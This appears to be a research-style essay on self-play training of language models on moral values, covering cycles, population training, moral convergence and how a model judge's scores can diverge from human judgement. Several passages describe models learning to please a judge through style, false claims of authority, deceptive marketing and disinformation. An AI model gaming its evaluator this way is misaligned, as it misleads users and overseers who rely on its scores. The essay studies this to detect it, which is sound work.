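One stable norm can be worse for everyone than another. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 points each if they hunt a stag together. Hunting a hare always earns 2, and hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Both "always stag" and "always hare" are equilibria. If two beginners choose at random, hunting stag earns 1.5 on average, so each learns to hunt hare. They end up in the worse equilibrium even though they agree on which is better.

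A norm can also be arbitrary. In one experiment, pairs of language models chose names and earned a reward for choosing the same one, and the population came to share a name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have been repeating what they had learned about such games from their training data.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that rewards for matching are known to produce conventions. It also describes simulations in which large enough populations that reach agreement always settle on the same word, because a slight preference built into the model grows stronger as the population grows. If a thousand copies of a model agree on a moral norm, the cause might likewise be a bias they all started with.

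Finally, a norm can benefit the players while harming everyone else. Two companies that compete in the same market every year can learn to keep their prices high because each knows the other would respond to a price cut. This is cooperation in their game, but their customers pay more. Reciprocity mainly protects those who can return a favour or punish a wrong. Farm animals and future generations can do neither, so players who learned only from each other's rewards and punishments would have no reason to consider them.

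## What the research on cycles and populations predicts for self-play on values

Most of the evidence on cycles and populations comes from games, arithmetic, code and preferences about writing. The predictions below extend this evidence to self-play on values by inference, and each depends on a premise that could be false. An example with an invented judge shows where the predictions come from.

### A judge that responds to persuasiveness and style

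Suppose a judge compares answers to moral dilemmas. Each answer has a persuasiveness score p and one of three styles. It tells a story about someone affected, appeals to a principle, or adds up the consequences. With this judge, stories beat principles, principles beat calculations, and calculations beat stories. The margin between answers x and y is

margin = p(x) − p(y) + c(x, y)

Here c is 0.3 if x has the winning style, −0.3 if it has the losing one, and 0 if the styles match. The chance that x wins is 50% plus the margin, capped at 100%. The formula does not include the quality of the advice.

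A program that trains only against its latest version might start by relying on calculations, switch to principles, then to stories, and back to calculations. Each version would beat the one before it 80% of the time, even though the fourth is the same as the first.

Real training would probably also make the answers more persuasive. If p rises by 0.05 with each version, the newest version gets these results against older ones.

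| Opponent | Margin from persuasiveness | Margin from style | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 version older | 0.05 | 0.3 | 85% |
| 2 versions older | 0.10 | −0.3 | 30% |
| 3 versions older | 0.15 | 0 | 65% |
| 4 versions older | 0.20 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 5 versions older | 0.25 | −0.3 | 45% |
| 6 versions older | 0.30 | 0 | 80% |

The newest version loses to two of these six and beats every version older than those six. A developer who had saved only every third version would see no losses. The losses would also disappear if p rose by more than 0.15 per version, because the progress over two versions would then exceed the 0.3 from style.

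Now suppose the program trains against an even mixture of the three styles, all equally persuasive. A story gains 0.3 against principles, loses 0.3 against calculations and draws with other stories, so its style gives it no advantage on average. The same is true of the other two styles, so the program can only do better by being more persuasive.

The three styles don't have to be equally common in the mixture. In a Nash equilibrium that uses all three, each existing answer has an average payoff of zero against the mixture, so a new answer's average payoff equals the amount by which its persuasiveness exceeds that of the existing answer in the same style.

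Population training would therefore stop this program from cycling, and then push it towards whatever persuades the judge. The advice would improve if good advice were the easiest way to persuade the judge, but the program would learn to sound confident if that were easier.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a trainable preference model with the same two parts. It gives each answer a score and a set of coordinates. The transitive part is the difference between two answers' scores, and the cyclic part is computed from their coordinates with a formula like the disc game's. The model uses the sum of the two parts to predict the odds that people prefer one answer to the other.

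With a small Gemma model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The improvement is too small to suggest that cycles dominate ordinary preferences, and some of it came from handling ties better. But a developer could fit the same model to verdicts on moral answers and compare the sizes of the two parts.

### Four predictions

| Prediction | Premise | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
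|---|---|---|---|
| Later versions beat their predecessors but lose to some older versions | Style matters more to the judge than the progress between versions | Losses to older versions that recur on new dilemmas | Every version beats all older ones |
| A larger population helps only if cycles thin out towards the top | A population has to cover the styles at its own level before it can move up | A fixed population keeps improving where clusters shrink and stalls where they grow | A fixed population keeps improving even though clusters grow |
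| Separate runs settle on different conventions | Several outcomes are stable, and training does not favour one of them | Runs do worse with each other's partners or judges than with their own | Runs do equally well with either |
| The judge's scores rise while those of a hidden human panel do not | The judge rewards something that is easier to increase than merit | The two scores move apart during training | Both keep rising together |

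### Losses to older versions

A developer could test the first prediction by saving every version and comparing every pair on dilemmas that no version had trained on. In the resulting win-rate table, losses to older versions would show up as stripes like those in the example.

The judge should be frozen, because training can change a model's judgement as well as its answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts about moral arguments, and had it compare arguments written by people before and after the training. The share of pairs it could not settle, because it declared a tie or changed its verdict when they swapped the order, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

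The judge should also see each pair in both orders. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair once in a random order, they found a few cycles among 20 models. The cycles disappeared when they averaged over both orders.

Telling a true win rate of 45% from an even split takes about 400 comparisons. Twenty versions make 190 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 76,000 comparisons, or twice that if each comparison is repeated with the order reversed. This is feasible with a model as judge but not with a human panel.

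Xu and colleagues' tournament adds a model to a ranking of 100 with about 7 match-ups instead of 99 by concentrating on opponents of similar strength. This works well for ranking models, but it would skip most of a model's old versions, which are the ones that could reveal a cycle.

*ShuttleArena* (2026) compares successive versions of agents that learned simulated badminton by self-play, using 200 rallies for each pair of versions. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but the ranking did not strictly follow the order of training.

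Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. When each new program had to beat all earlier winners, up to ten, instead of only the last one, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%.

These results make it plausible that training only against the latest version would produce cycles in other contests too, and that keeping old opponents would reduce them. They are weaker evidence about how often a moral judge would cause cycles, because both games have fixed win conditions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models, but this counts only slightly against the prediction because other developers had built the models separately and had not trained any of them to beat the others in front of this judge.

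### When a larger population would help

The second prediction depends on whether cycles become rarer among strong answers, as they seem to in Go, or more common, as in Blotto. A developer could sort the versions in the win-rate table into Nash clusters and see whether the clusters shrink towards the top. The developer could then repeat the training with populations of, say, 1, 3, 10 and 30 opponents, and find the smallest population that keeps improving.

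Language models make the clusters harder to count. A model can word one argument in fifty ways, and if the judge treats them all alike, a cluster of fifty answers could contain only one idea. Balduzzi and colleagues ignore such copies by treating the table of margins as a matrix and measuring its rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce the table.

In the example with three styles, the rank is at most 4, two from persuasiveness and two from style, however many versions the table contains, as long as no win rate reaches the 100% limit. A rank that kept growing as a developer looked at stronger answers would be a warning that the game resembles Blotto. Noise in the measured win rates also raises the rank, so only the larger patterns should count.

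Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games like Go have a narrow top because people like games in which practice helps and skill eventually matters more than style. People did not choose moral dilemmas because they are satisfying to practise, so this reason for expecting a narrow top does not apply to them.

The available experiments do not settle the matter. In *ShuttleArena*, agents that trained mainly against recent versions stopped improving after about 3 million steps. A wider range of opponents only delayed this plateau to between 5 and 6 million steps.

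*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained language models against each other on mathematics problems. Training a population did better than training a single model at every size tested, and a population of six did best. But about 41% of the contests were draws, as expected when problems have right answers, and draws leave less room for differences of style.

### Whether moral views converge under reflection

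Philosophers have long debated a similar question, which is whether people would come to agree about morality if they reflected for long enough.

Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Michael Smith holds that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we assume that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in that person's situation. He takes the agreement moral argument has already produced as some evidence that they would.

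John Rawls thought that reasonable people living in freedom would continue to hold different views of the good life, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. He still hoped they could agree on principles of justice. Sharon Street goes further and argues that someone could be fully informed and perfectly consistent and still value other people's suffering above everything else. On her view, people reflect by working out what their starting values imply, so people whose starting values differ enough won't necessarily end up agreeing.

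If Parfit and Smith are right, there may be few distinct strong moral answers, and a modest population could be enough for self-play. But many consistent views could survive any amount of reflection if Street is right.

However, lasting disagreement doesn't have to produce cycles. Suppose a hundred moral views survive reflection and the judge rates them all equally. Each would draw with the others, so a program might drift between them but would not cycle. A cycle requires the judge to prefer each view to the next and the last to the first.

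Conversely, people might agree after reflection while a particular judge still has circular preferences between ways of expressing what they agree on. In self-play, strength means success with the judge, so a narrow top might only mean there is one best way to succeed with that judge.

Developers could study convergence directly by training copies of a model on different moral traditions, having each respond to the others' objections over many rounds, and measuring how often their verdicts differ before and after. Agreement between copies with the same starting views would mean little, because they would share most of their assumptions.

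They would also have to measure verdicts rather than tone. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their model argue from five assigned ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics. Of the stylistic features that changed during training, 86% moved in the same direction under all five. The arguments sounded more alike, but the experiment could not show whether reflection would have made the frameworks converge, because the model was assigned them.

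### Models that may start near the top

The main counterargument to the predictions about cycles and populations is that language models do not start from random play. A model pretrained on human text has learned from centuries of moral argument, including the usual objections and replies. It may therefore start high on the spinning top, where a few opponents are enough to keep it improving.

Czarnecki and colleagues make the same point about game programs that first imitate people, and add that a program's design may also rule out many weak strategies. AlphaStar's dependence on human games fits this view. A comparison by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also fits it. They measured how often a model changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas when they reversed the order of the options.

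| Model | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% |
| After training on its own verdicts about arguments | 6.6% |
| Before training, with four worked examples in the prompt | 2.1% |

Four examples can't have taught the model much about ethics, so it could probably already give consistent verdicts. A drawback of the examples was that the model accepted the writer's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts asking for advice, up from 5.2%.

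The counterargument is a good reason to think long cycles through obviously bad answers are unlikely. A pretrained model would hardly ever defend torture for fun, so it should not need an opponent that does. The counterargument is less convincing for unfamiliar arguments. KataGo was far stronger than any human and still lost to a trick that almost nobody had tried. Human text covers the arguments people have used on each other, but it may contain few that exploit the weaknesses of a particular model judge.

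A high start would also be a disadvantage if cycles became more common towards the top, as they do in Blotto, because the model would begin where it needed the most opponents. The aim of self-play on values is to go beyond the views in human text, and pretraining is a less reliable guide beyond those views.

A developer could test the counterargument by running the same training from several models of different capability and finding the smallest population that avoids cycles for each. If the counterargument is right, more capable starting models should need fewer opponents, so population training would take less compute. The fourth prediction would be unaffected, because a model that starts near the top of a judge's ranking is still being trained to please that judge.

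### Whether separate runs agree

Two training runs can reach different conventions and each look successful with its own partners, as the Diplomacy programs did. In self-play on values, this is most plausible when copies of a model have to cooperate, because several arrangements can be stable, or when each run trains its own judge, because the two judges can diverge.

If a single frozen judge compares two answers and one answer's gain is the other's loss, different conventions should do little harm, because equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable.

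When copies cooperate, the developer can test them by pairing models from separate runs and checking whether they reach agreement as often as with their usual partners. When each run has its own judge, the developer can swap the judges between runs. For example, judge A might approve 80% of run A's answers and 60% of run B's.

- If judge B approves 60% of A's answers and 80% of B's, each run has its own standard.
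- If judge B also approves 80% of A's answers and 60% of B's, run A has probably just learned to write answers that both judges like.

Asking the original judge, from before training, to assess both sets would help to show which run had moved further from the starting standard.

The limited evidence available points against the prediction. Kumar and colleagues ran their Core War experiment 96 times from different starting programs. They described each program's behaviour by how well it did against 317 human-written programs, and these profiles became more alike over the rounds even though the code did not. The effect was weak and appeared only when averaged over many runs. All 96 runs also shared Core War's fixed win condition, so they had a common target.

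De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model three times, changing either the source of the dilemmas or whether training acted directly on the model's private reasoning. All three runs moved towards a similar style, using words like "must" and "should" more often. But the runs started from the same model and therefore the same judge, so they are a poor test of whether judges with different starting points would agree. A better test would use models from different developers.

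### What a hidden human panel could show

The fourth prediction is the most important for anyone who hopes that self-play will improve a model's values, because it could hold even without cycles. To test it, a panel of people would rate answers from different stages of training without knowing which stage produced each one. The developer should not use the ratings in training, or use them repeatedly to choose between runs, since that would gradually select for models that please the panel.

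A model's average win rate against a copy of itself is 50% however much it improves. The judge and the panel should therefore both compare each version's answers with the same set of older answers.

In arithmetic, a model's ratings of its own answers rose while its accuracy stayed flat. Persuasion experiments suggest that something similar can happen when an audience judges by opinion and there is no answer key. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

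| Setting | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so real people might have reacted differently, but a model trained on values would often have a simulated judge too.

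*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a more encouraging overall result. Its researchers evolved instructions for winning debates before a judge who could not see the passage under discussion. But several of the evolved instructions had the debater begin by presenting itself as a leading authority on the topic, which would help a wrong answer as much as a right one. So training for persuasion can improve a model while also teaching it tricks.

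The closest experiment on values partially supports the prediction. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that after training, their model's accuracy on fables with known morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In everyday disputes, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). It gave far fewer indirect answers, so a user might easily have thought it was a better adviser. No people rated its arguments after training, though that would be the most relevant measurement.

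A developer could estimate the danger before training starts. Zhou multiplied the share of a model's answers that were wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepted. Settings with a higher product later developed a larger gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For values, the developer would have to use the panel's verdicts in place of the truth. If the panel rejected 30% of the answers and the judge accepted half of those, the product would be 0.15, compared with about 0.5 in Zhou's main arithmetic experiment.

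Testing the prediction also depends on how long training runs. Kenton and colleagues found that a model takes longer to learn to fool its judge when there is a critic. It learned sooner with a weaker judge, but an extra round of debate offset this. The judge's and the panel's scores might rise together for a while and separate later, so an early joint rise would not refute the prediction.

If the judge's score rose but the panel's did not, the model might have learned to please the judge, but it might also have reached better moral views that the panel did not yet recognize.

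Asking the panel again might help to distinguish answers that are ahead of the panel from answers that rely on tricks. After the first ratings, the developer could show people the best arguments on both sides, give them a few weeks, and have them rate the same answers again. Ratings should rise if the answers were ahead of the panel, and fall if they relied on tricks that people can see through after reading the replies. But the second ratings would be useful only if reflection tends to improve people's moral views, and Street's argument gives a reason to doubt that it always does.
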